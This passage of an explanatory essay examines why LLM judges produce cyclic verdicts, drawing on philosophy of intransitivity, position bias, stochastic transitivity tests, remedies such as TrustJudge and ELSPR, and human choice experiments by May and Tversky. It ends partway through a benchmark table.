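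The argument then uses the principle that anything worse than something bad is itself bad. Life 5 is worse than life 4, so life 5 is bad. Life 6 is worse than life 5, so it is bad too, and the same reasoning continues to life 26. But life 1 is supposed to be worse than life 26, so life 1 is also bad, even though Nebel chose the amount of ecstasy so that life 1 would not be bad. This derivation does not assume transitivity.

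Someone who accepts the cycle can avoid the contradiction by denying that anything is good or bad, which Nebel considers absurd, or by rejecting the principle about badness. The principle is well supported. Anyone taller than a tall person is also tall by the same standard. And if there is strong reason to want one outcome and even stronger reason to want a second, there must be strong reason to want the second.

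Temkin has suggested that "hairy" breaks this pattern. If we keep adding hairs to a head while spreading them a little less evenly, each head may seem hairier than the last, though the final one has a large bald patch and isn't hairy. Nebel finds this hard to believe, because whatever makes one head hairier than another should also count towards whether it is hairy. He admits he has no decisive argument for the principle. Still, a defender of the cycle has to explain how something good could be worse than something that isn't, which is harder to defend than what the original spectrum seemed to require.

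If we keep transitivity, we must reject one of the judgements about the lives. Nebel tentatively blames vagueness. One extra dollar never seems to make a poor person rich, yet a billionaire is rich, so something must be wrong with the claim about the extra dollar, even if nobody can name the dollar at which it fails. The claim that every life is worse than its predecessor may fail in the same way. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, agrees that at least some spectrum arguments arise from vagueness, though they differ in form from the puzzle about riches. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that in a related spectrum, made of populations, some members are merely "almost better" than their neighbours, a relation that isn't transitive even though "better" is.

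These solutions have a problem too. In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) accept that one can block the argument by denying that every life is worse than its predecessor, either because some neighbours are incommensurable (neither is better and they aren't equally good) or because it is indeterminate which is better. But they show that when the first life is radically worse than the last, as agony is than a hangnail, the incommensurability or indeterminacy has to be unusually severe. Such severity is hard to accept between two lives that differ so little.

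According to *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, people compare such lives with a heuristic based on similarity. They tend to disregard a respect in which two options are nearly alike, so when they compare neighbours they look at duration and hardly at intensity. They thus disregard 25 small differences in intensity that together separate agony from a hangnail. This is a reason to trust the judgements about neighbours less than transitivity, though it doesn't refute those judgements.

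On balance, line 2 looks more secure than the judgements that conflict with it, although philosophers still disagree. Even if Temkin were right, that alone would not justify the cycle in the patient's judge. The Essentially Comparative View allows cycles only when different factors really are relevant to different pairs. Anyone defending the cycle would have to identify those factors for drafts A, B and C, and explain why an incomplete list of warning signs should matter less to the patient when the rival draft has none.

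### The same draft beside a different rival

One can also defend the verdicts without rejecting either premise, by arguing that the A the judge compared with B may not be the same object as the A it compared with C.

Broome discusses a case that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle. But Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when the alternative was Rome would not. So "home" was really two options, and his preferences form an order:

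home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (instead of mountaineering).

Maurice's explanation is reasonable, but its method can remove any cycle. If we label each draft by the one it is compared with, the judge has compared A-beside-B with B-beside-A, B-beside-C with C-beside-B, and C-beside-A with A-beside-C. Each of these six objects appears in only one comparison, so we can match all three verdicts by scoring every winner 1 and every loser 0. The proof that no numbers can represent a cycle assumed that A has the same number in both of its comparisons, which no longer holds under the new labels. If a judge contradicts itself on the same pair, adding the time of the comparison to each label removes the contradiction too.

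Broome calls this the emptiness problem. If any redescription is allowed, no set of choices could violate transitivity, so transitivity would require nothing. He offers two remedies. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people draw distinctions as finely as they like but requires indifference wherever a distinction gives no reason for a preference. Either remedy restores the cycle unless Maurice's fear of looking like a coward is a good enough reason to care which trip he turned down.

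In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, a principle close to the first remedy. He needs it because the academic could otherwise escape exploitation by claiming that she dislikes contract A− more when she could have kept A.

Both philosophers give up the idea that rationality concerns only how preferences fit together, since their principles imply that some individual preferences are irrational. Broome draws this conclusion himself and argues that the moderate Humean position collapses. Mamou disagrees, arguing that decision theory assumes a description of the options that captures everything the agent cares about, and so can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. He also discusses a more permissive test by Dreier, who would ask Maurice whether he cares about having turned down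 the mountains. Dreier counts Maurice's preferences as rational if he does, and as irrational if he simply hadn't noticed that they were cyclic. Mamou objects that the test, as Dreier makes it precise, wrongly passes some people and fails others whose reasons are as good as Maurice's.

The patient's judge reads draft A differently depending on the draft beside it. A's brief mention of the warning signs looks like a strength beside draft B, which leaves them out, and like an omission beside draft C, which lists them carefully. But the patient will read only one answer and will never know what it was compared with. A gives her the same words, information and gaps in either case. Nothing about her situation makes it rational to prefer A-beside-B to A-beside-C, or the reverse, so by Broome's and Gustafsson's principles they are a single outcome rather than two, and the verdicts still form a cycle.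 Maurice's case is different because he has to live with having turned down the mountains.

The answer would change if the patient also received the rival draft. If the chatbot showed her two drafts side by side and marked one as recommended, C's list of symptoms would fill the gap in A, so recommending A beside C would be a different outcome from recommending A beside B. A developer can therefore decide whether two outcomes are different by looking at what reaches the user, regardless of how the judge processed the text.

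A change in the judge's reading may still help explain the error. Draft C may have drawn attention to a weakness that A had all along, in which case the judge had less information when it preferred A to B. Or the judge may have interpreted an ambiguous sentence in A as advice about dosage in one comparison and about drug interactions in the other, and so misread A at least once. A itself did not get better or worse in either case.

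### At least one false verdict

If "better than" is transitive and each draft is the same object in all three comparisons, at least one of the three verdicts is false. This holds even if "better" is vague. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome assumes that a vague word has many admissible precise versions, and that a sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. On every precise version of "better", at least one verdict in the cycle is false. But the false verdict may differ from version to version, and then there is no fact about which one is the mistake.

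A judge can give a false verdict without being irrational. Suppose a judge is unsure how three drafts compare and considers three rankings, from best to worst, equally likely: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Draft A is ahead of B in two of the three rankings, B is ahead of C in two, and C is ahead of A in two. If the judge has to name the draft that is more likely to be better in each pair, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Its probabilities are consistent, and it could even know that exactly one of its verdicts is false.

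The cycle does not show which verdicts are false. If the three drafts have a strict order, six orders are possible. Three of them make one verdict false, a different one in each case, and the other three make two verdicts false. If the drafts are all equally good, every verdict is false. A judge with a consistent ranking can do better than a cyclic one, by making no errors, or worse, by reversing the whole order.

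Removing the cycle also does not necessarily remove the error. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, so that only "C over A" is wrong. Reversing that verdict corrects the judge. Reversing either of the other two also produces a consistent ranking, but with two false verdicts instead of one. A developer who reversed a verdict at random would make the judge less accurate two times out of three.

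## Random error and order effects

If "better than" is transitive, at least one verdict in the judge's cycle is false. The simplest explanation is that the judge has a stable ranking of the three drafts on ibuprofen and departed from it by mistake in one or more verdicts. Similarly, kitchen scales whose readings vary by a few grams might show a bag of flour as heavier than a bag of sugar, the sugar as heavier than a bag of rice, and the rice as heavier than the flour. We would conclude that the bags weigh about the same and the scales are imprecise.

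### How often chance produces a cycle

If the judge can't tell the drafts apart and picks at random from each pair, the eight possible sets of verdicts are equally likely. Two of them are cycles, so a cycle occurs 25 percent of the time.

A judge with a definite ranking can cycle almost as often. Suppose it ranks the drafts A, B, C, but only loosely, so that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are 0.6 and P(A,C) is 0.7. If the three verdicts are independent, a cycle can come about in two ways:

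1. A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108.
2. B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.112.

The total is 22 percent, although this judge favours the higher-ranked draft in every pair.

More reliable judges produce fewer cycles, but most of their errors don't produce one. Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C, and a judge gets each of the three pairs wrong independently with probability e. The judge then cycles with probability e(1 − e), which is 4.75 percent when e is 5 percent. A single wrong verdict between neighbours, such as B over A, produces the ranking B, A, C instead of a cycle. At an error rate of 5 percent, about 14 percent of rounds contain a wrong verdict, and only a third of those rounds show a cycle.

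### From verdicts to choice probabilities

If random error explains the cycles, any single round of verdicts can be cyclic by chance. The transitivity requirement therefore applies to the judge's choice probabilities, which describe how it would choose over many rounds, rather than to the verdicts themselves. This requirement has two common versions.

Weak stochastic transitivity holds if, whenever a judge picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The answers can then be ranked, possibly with ties, so that the judge picks each answer over any lower-ranked one more than half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires, in such cases, that the judge pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B and at least as often as it picks B over C. Every judge that fits the Bradley–Terry model satisfies both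 conditions, because A's lead in score over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C.

Neither condition rules out cycles in single rounds, as four imaginary judges show.

| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak condition | Strong condition | Rounds with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | holds | holds | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | holds | holds | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | holds | fails | 28% |
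| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | fails | 28% |

The judge in the last row has a real cycle, meaning it picks A over B, B over C and C over A more often than not. The judge in the third row has a ranking but cycles just as often, so the cycle rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

It can still rule some things out. Write a, b and c for the amounts by which P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) exceed one half. Multiplying out the two products gives

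cycle rate = 1/4 + ab + bc + ca.

If the judge has a real cycle, all three amounts are positive and the rate is above 25 percent, whereas the rate can't exceed 25 percent if the strong condition holds. This threshold applies only to repeated rounds on the same three answers. A rate of 4 percent across many different triples might come from a judge that occasionally errs on all of them, or from one that cycles every time on one triple in 25.

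The weak condition is the more plausible requirement on a judge, because a sensible judge can break the strong one when some comparisons are easier than others. For example, a judge might prefer draft A to a copy with one sentence missing 95 percent of the time, since the texts are otherwise identical and the gap is obvious. It might prefer the shortened copy to draft B 55 percent of the time, and A to B 56 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the judge to prefer A to B at least 95 percent of the time, but a judge can reasonably find that comparison harder.

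### Testing for a stable order

Separating random error from a real cycle requires repeating the same comparisons many times. If the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 60 out of 100 comparisons, chance is a poor explanation, because a fair coin lands heads at least 60 times in 100 flips only about 3 percent of the time. If the cycle fades with more comparisons, it was probably error.

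Most earlier tests start from the assumption that weak stochastic transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. Biologists have used tests of this kind on the choices of honey bees and gray jays. But, as Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out, finding no such evidence doesn't show that a ranking exists. There may simply have been too few comparisons. Toyoda's test therefore assumes that the condition fails and accepts a ranking only if the data make every cycle implausible. For three answers, with n comparisons of each pair, it works like this:

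1. Compute the share of comparisons that A won against B, B against C, and C against A.
2. For each share x, compute D = 2n[x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2 − 2x)]. This is zero when x is one half and grows as x moves away from it.
3. Add up D for the shares above one half, and separately for the shares below one half. The test statistic T is the smaller sum.

In a perfect cycle, all three shares lie on the same side of one half, so T is zero. T is large only when there is clear evidence that at least one share is above one half and at least one is below. The test accepts a ranking at the 5 percent level if T exceeds 4.23.

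Suppose the loosely ranking judge compares each pair 100 times, and its verdicts match its choice probabilities exactly. The shares are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The two shares above one half contribute 4.03 each, and the share below contributes 16.46. T is the smaller of the two sides' totals, 8.05, and the test accepts the ranking. With only 50 comparisons per pair, T is 4.03 and the test doesn't accept it. With three per pair, as in several studies of LLM judges, T can't exceed 4.16 even if every verdict agrees with the ranking, so the test can't accept it.

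With more than three answers, T is the smallest value over all triples, so one doubtful triple is enough to block the conclusion. Toyoda proves that the false-positive rate still doesn't depend on the number of answers, at least when there are many comparisons per pair. In 2,000 simulated runs of a real cycle with probabilities of 0.6, the test never accepted a ranking.

These tests assume that repeated verdicts are independent. At temperature zero, a language model picks its most likely output and so mostly repeats itself, which means a hundred identical verdicts may contain little more information than one. The tests also assume that each pair's choice probability is fixed, but if the model draws on a mixture of orderings, its verdicts within a round would be correlated. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports intransitivity in language models'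 choices that neither sampling noise around a single ranking nor order effects can explain.

### Position bias

A judge that always picks the first draft it is shown can produce a cycle without preferring any draft. Shown (A,B), (B,C) and (C,A), it picks A, B and C, which is a cycle. Shown (A,B), (B,C) and (A,C), it picks A, B and A, which is a ranking. Repeating the first arrangement a hundred times would give a hundred identical cycles, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a real cyclic preference. If the order within each pair is random, two of the eight possible arrangements produce a cycle, so the judge cycles 25 percent of the time, the same rate as if it chose by coin toss.

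Position bias is a systematic error. If a developer asks about each pair in both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer reverses its choice on every pair, and its apparent preferences disappear.

Real judges have milder biases, which differ in size and direction. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 language models which of two questions they would rather answer. Models that always reason before answering, or decide when to, had an average bias equivalent to choosing their favoured position 63 percent of the time between equally attractive options. For the other models, the figure was 79 percent. On a second set of choices, between work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1.

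The direction of order bias can change with the material. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, language models judged which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict after the texts swapped places, it favoured whichever text came first in 97 percent of the cases with school texts, but in only 3 percent of the cases with essays. A developer therefore can't simply use the bias measured on one task to correct a judge's verdicts on another.

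Position bias also has the most influence when the answers are close in quality. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict for 96 percent of the pairs of school texts that teachers had rated furthest apart, and for 66 percent of the pairs rated closest together. Random error follows the same pattern, so the two are hard to separate when each pair is judged in only one order.

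### Two older judges on AlpacaEval

The most detailed study of non-transitive judges so far, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. It used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with answers from many language models. For each instruction and each pair of answers, the researchers recorded the probability that the judge would name the first model's answer as the better one. They presented the answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the four results. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

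They then chose four trios of models, ranging from one with wide gaps in performance to one in which all three models were about equally good. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0 to 8.5 percent of instructions, depending on the trio, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's for 20.9 to 22.9 percent.

Those figures include many patterns with ties. When the researchers dropped the tie band, so that nearly every comparison had a winner, the rates fell to 0.25 to 2.9 percent for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25 to 2.0 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, therefore produced strict cycles about as rarely as GPT-4-Turbo, even though it was non-transitive far more often by the first count.

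The ties came largely from position bias. For more than 96 percent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed the direction of at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences. When one order favours the first model and the other favours the second, the average is near one half. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never have cyclic preferences, and the researchers suggest that other fixed biases, such as this one, determined the preferences that remained after averaging.

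GPT-4-Turbo was most often non-transitive when the three models being compared were similar. The rate was twice as high for the trio with the narrowest gaps as for the trio with the widest, and the rate of strict cycles rose from 0.25 to 2.9 percent. The same trend appeared across all 6,840 ordered trios of 20 models. The error diagnosis predicts this, since verdicts on similar answers are closer to coin tosses. But the researchers suggest that the judge's hidden criteria may work like rock, paper, scissors when answers are close in quality, which would also explain the trend.

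Their evidence is that some non-transitive cases remained even where order made no difference. In the closest trio, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs for 217 instructions, and one of these was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. One case out of 217 is weak evidence for a second cause. But the comparison doesn't show that position bias caused the other 67 either. Where order doesn't change a judge's verdicts, the answers probably differ clearly, so random error would rarely produce a cycle anyway.

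The researchers also tried to make GPT-4-Turbo's preferences more transitive by changing the prompt. They gave it a checklist of questions about each instruction, had it write out its reasoning first, or allowed it to declare a tie. The counts are again for the closest trio.

| Prompt | Instructions where order changed no verdict | Non-transitive, with tie band | Non-transitive, without tie band |
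|---|---|---|---|
| Name the better answer | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| With checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| With written reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist made almost no difference on its own. Written reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but more than doubled the number of non-transitive cases, which is evidence against blaming cycles on position bias alone. Part of the increase may be an artefact of averaging. A judge that reaches a firm conclusion through reasoning gives probabilities near 0 or 1, so if its conclusion changes with the order, the average is close to one half and counts as a tie. But the count without the tie band also doubled. Allowing ties raised that count further, but raised or lowered the count with the tie band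 depending on the checklist.

In the last row, 10 of the non-transitive cases were among the 181 instructions where order made no difference. These 10 cases are better evidence of a second cause than the one case in 217, although the researchers can't identify it.

The study's practical concern was that AlpacaEval ranks models by how often each beats a single baseline. The researchers produced 20 rankings, each with a different baseline. Only 20 percent of models held the same place in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61 percent of places on average. The rankings differed even though the models' overall win rates contained no strict cycles, because the sizes of the wins were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but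 it won 72 percent. Gaps of a few points are enough to reorder models of similar strength. A strict cycle did appear between Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus when the researchers used one randomly chosen verdict per pair and instruction instead of averaging four.

### Newer judges

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes recent work as showing that intransitivity is common, varies between models and tasks, and is worse in weaker judges. But the published rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things.

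Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted only strict cycles. Four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, judged eight summaries of each of 30 news articles from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Each model compared every pair of summaries three times on each of four criteria: coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Between 0.8 and 4.1 percent of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge and the criterion, but between 33 and 67 percent of articles had at least one cycle.

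Even a low rate of cyclic triples can produce cycles in many articles, because the eight summaries of each article form 56 triples. If each triple had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being cyclic, 36 percent of articles would contain a cycle. When Llama-3.1-70B judged coherence, 0.8 percent of triples were cyclic and 33 percent of articles contained a cycle. Mistral-Small-3.1 had a rate of 4.1 percent, which would produce cycles in about 90 percent of articles if triples were independent, but its cycles were concentrated in only 50 percent of them.

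Gupta and Kumar call the cycles sparse noise in one place, but elsewhere they cite this concentration as evidence that the cycles are not random noise. Random error also produces clusters, however. In a consistent ranking of eight summaries, reversing the verdict between the best and the worst creates six cycles, while reversing one between neighbours creates none. Error is also more likely for some articles than for others. For one article, 17 of Mistral-Small's 56 triples were cyclic, which is no better than the average of 14 that coin tosses would give. Fluency generally had the most articles with a cycle, and the summaries in SummEval are almost uniformly fluent, so there is little difference to judge.

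The low overall rates may be partly due to the design. The reported 40,320 calls are exactly the number needed for three repeats in a single order. If the summaries always appeared in the same sequence, a judge that always picked the first one would produce a perfectly consistent ranking with no cycles.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* presented each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie. All six of its judges, the newest of which were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, had strict-cycle rates that rounded to 0.0 percent. This procedure accounts for part of the result. A judge that chose at random would give matching verdicts in both orders only half the time, so its strict-cycle rate would fall from 25 percent to about 3 percent. In nearly all the other non-transitive triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. The rate of such triples for each judge correlated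 strongly (0.93) with how often its verdict changed after a swap.

The researchers argue that a judge that fits the Bradley–Terry model should be expected to change verdicts on close pairs, and that these changes do little harm. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, kept its verdict for only 22 percent of pairs of school texts when the order was swapped, while GPT-5.4-nano kept 78 percent. Yet the two models' rankings of the texts correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano). Consistency on pairs that were far apart predicted accuracy well, unlike consistency on close pairs.

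Strict cycles are more common in some other settings. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had models judge long answers to questions from sites such as Reddit, taking the majority of three verdicts on each pair. They report cycles in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5-flash. These rates exclude some triples that could not have formed a cycle, so they are higher than rates over all triples would be. Swapping the order of the answers also changed agreement with people least for GPT-4o and most for Gemini-2.5-flash, but with only three judges this pattern is no more than suggestive.

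*AI Revealed Preferences* covers the widest range of models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it concerns what models choose to do rather than how they judge answers. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, and answered the one it picked in each pair. More capable models produced fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with a general index of capability). They also had stronger preferences, which may be enough to explain the trend, because random error is less likely to reverse a strong preference.

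The cycle count used raw choices, so position bias also contributed to it. Without the six models with the strongest biases, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the work tasks, the correlation shrank to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues still prefer the unfiltered figures, arguing that the choices are incoherent whether the cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent preferences.

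That is reasonable for somebody who relies on the choices, but wrong as a claim about judgement. A model that always picks the first option can appear to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but it hasn't compared them by any standard. Its developer should fix how it processes the prompt, and arguments about whether "better than" is transitive are irrelevant to that fix.

### Remedies that assume the judge has a ranking

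Two of the remedies are safe even if error does not cause the cycles. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to compare each pair in both orders produced 17 to 44 percent fewer non-transitive cases than choosing one order at random. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it produced slightly more non-transitive cases, because so many of the model's contradictory verdicts averaged out to ties.

Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict slowly reduces the cycles caused by random error. For the judge with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, three repeats lower the cycle rate from 22 to 19 percent, and eleven lower it to 10 percent. If the judge has a real cycle, with a probability of 0.6 at each step, eleven repeats raise the rate from 28 to 44 percent, which makes the cycle easier to detect.

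*TrustJudge* starts from the finding that most violations of transitivity involve ties. Its baseline records a tie whenever the two presentation orders give different winners. TrustJudge adds up the judge's probabilities over both orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the baseline records a tie, while TrustJudge picks A by 1.3 to 0.7. A second version keeps the verdict from the order with lower perplexity, meaning that the text is more predictable to the model.

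With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the inconsistency rate (the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation) fell from 15.22 to 4.40 percent. The researchers also report that the judge matched the reference verdicts more often. But their measure counts every tie as wrong when the reference names a winner, so even breaking ties by coin toss would have improved the score.

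TrustJudge's addition of probabilities would not remove a firm cycle. It does remove ties, and some ties carry information. If neither draft A nor draft C is better, a judge's wavering between them is accurate, and a developer who sees the tie might send both drafts to a doctor. If TrustJudge breaks the tie, the developer sees only a winner. The method does have a tolerance setting that keeps narrow differences as ties, and the researchers recommend a small positive value.

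Other remedies change the judge's verdicts. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, then compared the resulting rankings with human ones. Agreement rose for one of the four judges, stayed the same for two and fell for the other.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, apply a similar idea to training data. They used verdicts from a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, to train a much smaller judge. Before training, they looked for groups of answers in which a chain of wins or ties led from every answer to every other. They ranked the answers in each group by number of wins, then deleted every verdict that disagreed with the ranking. This removed about 20 percent of the data.

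The small judge's non-transitivity fell from 64.28 to 50.50 percent on average. These figures are high because they give the share of answers that belong to a cyclic group, and a few ties can put many answers in one group. Deleting 20 percent of the verdicts at random didn't have the same effect, so it evidently mattered which verdicts the filter removed. But agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6 percentage points, from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

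Each of the patient's three drafts wins once and loses once, so the filter treats all three pairs as ties and discards the verdicts. Under the error diagnosis, this is a modest success, because little is lost if C beat A by chance. Under the other diagnoses, the filter deletes the evidence. If C beat A because it has the better list of symptoms, for example, the new judge doesn't get that example.

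## Comparison on several criteria

A judge that makes no mistakes about the drafts can still produce the patient's cycle if it compares them on several criteria. Suppose it scores each draft on accuracy, clarity and safety advice, and any doctor would give the same scores.

| Draft | Accuracy | Clarity | Safety advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

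If the judge prefers the draft that wins on more criteria, it picks A over B for accuracy and safety advice, B over C for accuracy and clarity, and C over A for clarity and safety advice. The cycle would recur each time the judge repeated the comparisons, whatever order it saw the drafts in, so the remedies for random error would not remove it.

Adding up the points gives a three-way tie instead. If A's account of the pharmacology earned 9 points for accuracy rather than 3, A's total would rise to 12 and A would win outright. But counting the criteria each answer wins would still produce a cycle, because A already beat both rivals on accuracy and would still lose to C on the other two criteria. The cycle therefore comes from the counting rule, which records who won on each criterion but not by how much.

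Requiring a larger majority of criteria doesn't prevent cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, imagine somebody who prefers one option to another only if it ranks higher on at least eleven of twelve criteria. Even this rule can produce a cycle among twelve options if every criterion ranks them in the same circular order but each starts from a different option.

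Cycles can also arise when the options don't all have scores on the same criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite an experiment in which people gave more weight to a criterion when both options had a score on it. Suppose student X has an A in English and a B in maths, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in maths and a B in history. Someone who compares each pair mainly on the subject they share will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. An LLM judge could easily do the same, since two answers to a question rarely cover exactly the same points.

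### Experiments on people

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who rely on many criteria can be expected to have circular preferences. In his experiment, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe it, 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage candidates. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off; B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The candidates' ranks on the three attributes match those of the patient's drafts.

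Seventeen of the 62 students (27 percent) had cyclic preferences, about what coin tosses would produce. But all seventeen preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. With coin tosses, seventeen cycles would all run in the same direction only about once in 65,000 times, so May reasonably concluded that these students were choosing the candidate who was better on more attributes. The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. The experiment was informal and the choices were hypothetical, but it shows why the direction of an AI judge's cycles is worth recording, since a developer who knows only how often they occur could mistake a consistent rule for noise.

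Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a different rule, the lexicographic semiorder. Somebody who follows it compares options on the most important attribute and turns to the next one only if the difference is too small to matter. An employer might hire the more intelligent of two applicants, but treat a gap of less than three IQ points as a tie and hire the more experienced one. If each applicant in a line has an IQ two points higher and a little less experience than the one before, the employer will prefer each applicant to the next, but the last to the first.

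To test this, Tversky designed five gambles. The first offered $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each subsequent gamble paid 25 cents less but was 1/24 more likely to win, so the last offered $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The payoffs appeared as numbers, but the probabilities appeared only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices suggested they might be intransitive. Over five weeks, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

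Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them by a statistically significant margin. One preferred each gamble to the next between 75 and 85 percent of the time, but chose the last over the first 85 percent of the time. Another explained that he went by the payoff when the gambles were close and by the probability when they were far apart. He didn't think this could make his choices intransitive, though he wasn't sure.

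In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected the participants, taking 15 out of 36, and this time adjusted the applicants' scores based on how large a difference each student seemed to ignore. About 31 percent of triples were intransitive. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 20 percent, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30 percent.

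These experiments show that some people can be led into stable cycles, but not that such cycles are common, because Tversky chose both the people and the options with cycles in mind. Even the narrower conclusion is disputed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences. In four later studies of choices between gambles, Birnbaum (2010) found that most people combined the gambles' attributes and that very few showed the cycles predicted by a variant of Tversky's rule.

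Tversky also proved a more general result about rules that apply a function to the difference between two options on each attribute and add up the results. With three or more attributes, such a rule guarantees transitivity only if every function is linear, meaning that it multiplies the difference by a fixed weight.

The patient's drafts show how easily other functions produce cycles. Suppose the judge takes the square root of each difference, so that a lead of 2 points counts as 1.41. Draft A then gains 1 on accuracy and 1 on safety advice against B, loses 1.41 on clarity, and wins by 0.59. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. If the judge squares the differences instead, a lead of 2 counts as 4 and the cycle runs the other way. The judge takes account of the size of every difference in both cases, so a cycle doesn't prove that a judge has overlooked something.

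### Language models and gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave gambles like Tversky's to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's open models from 2023 and 2024. They used five sets of five gambles, three of them credited to Tversky. They presented every pair to each model in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all.

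The researchers tested whether the choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and whether they could have come from a mixture of orderings, in which the model draws one ranking at random from a set for each choice. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, and only one of these was a test of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved chat or instruct models, which are further trained to follow instructions, and seven involved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct.

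This is weak evidence that language models avoid Tversky's rule. The prompts gave the probabilities as fractions or percentages, whereas Tversky had deliberately made them hard to compare. In one set of gambles credited to him, the paper prints values that differ from his, and two of the gambles are worse than a third in both payoff and probability. A model with no preferences, only position bias, would pass both tests because Song and colleagues combined the two orders of each pair.

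### Cycles in benchmarks and training data

Benchmarks that rank language models on several measures can cycle without any judge at all. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined results for 23 models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. These are the figures for three of the models on formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
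|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

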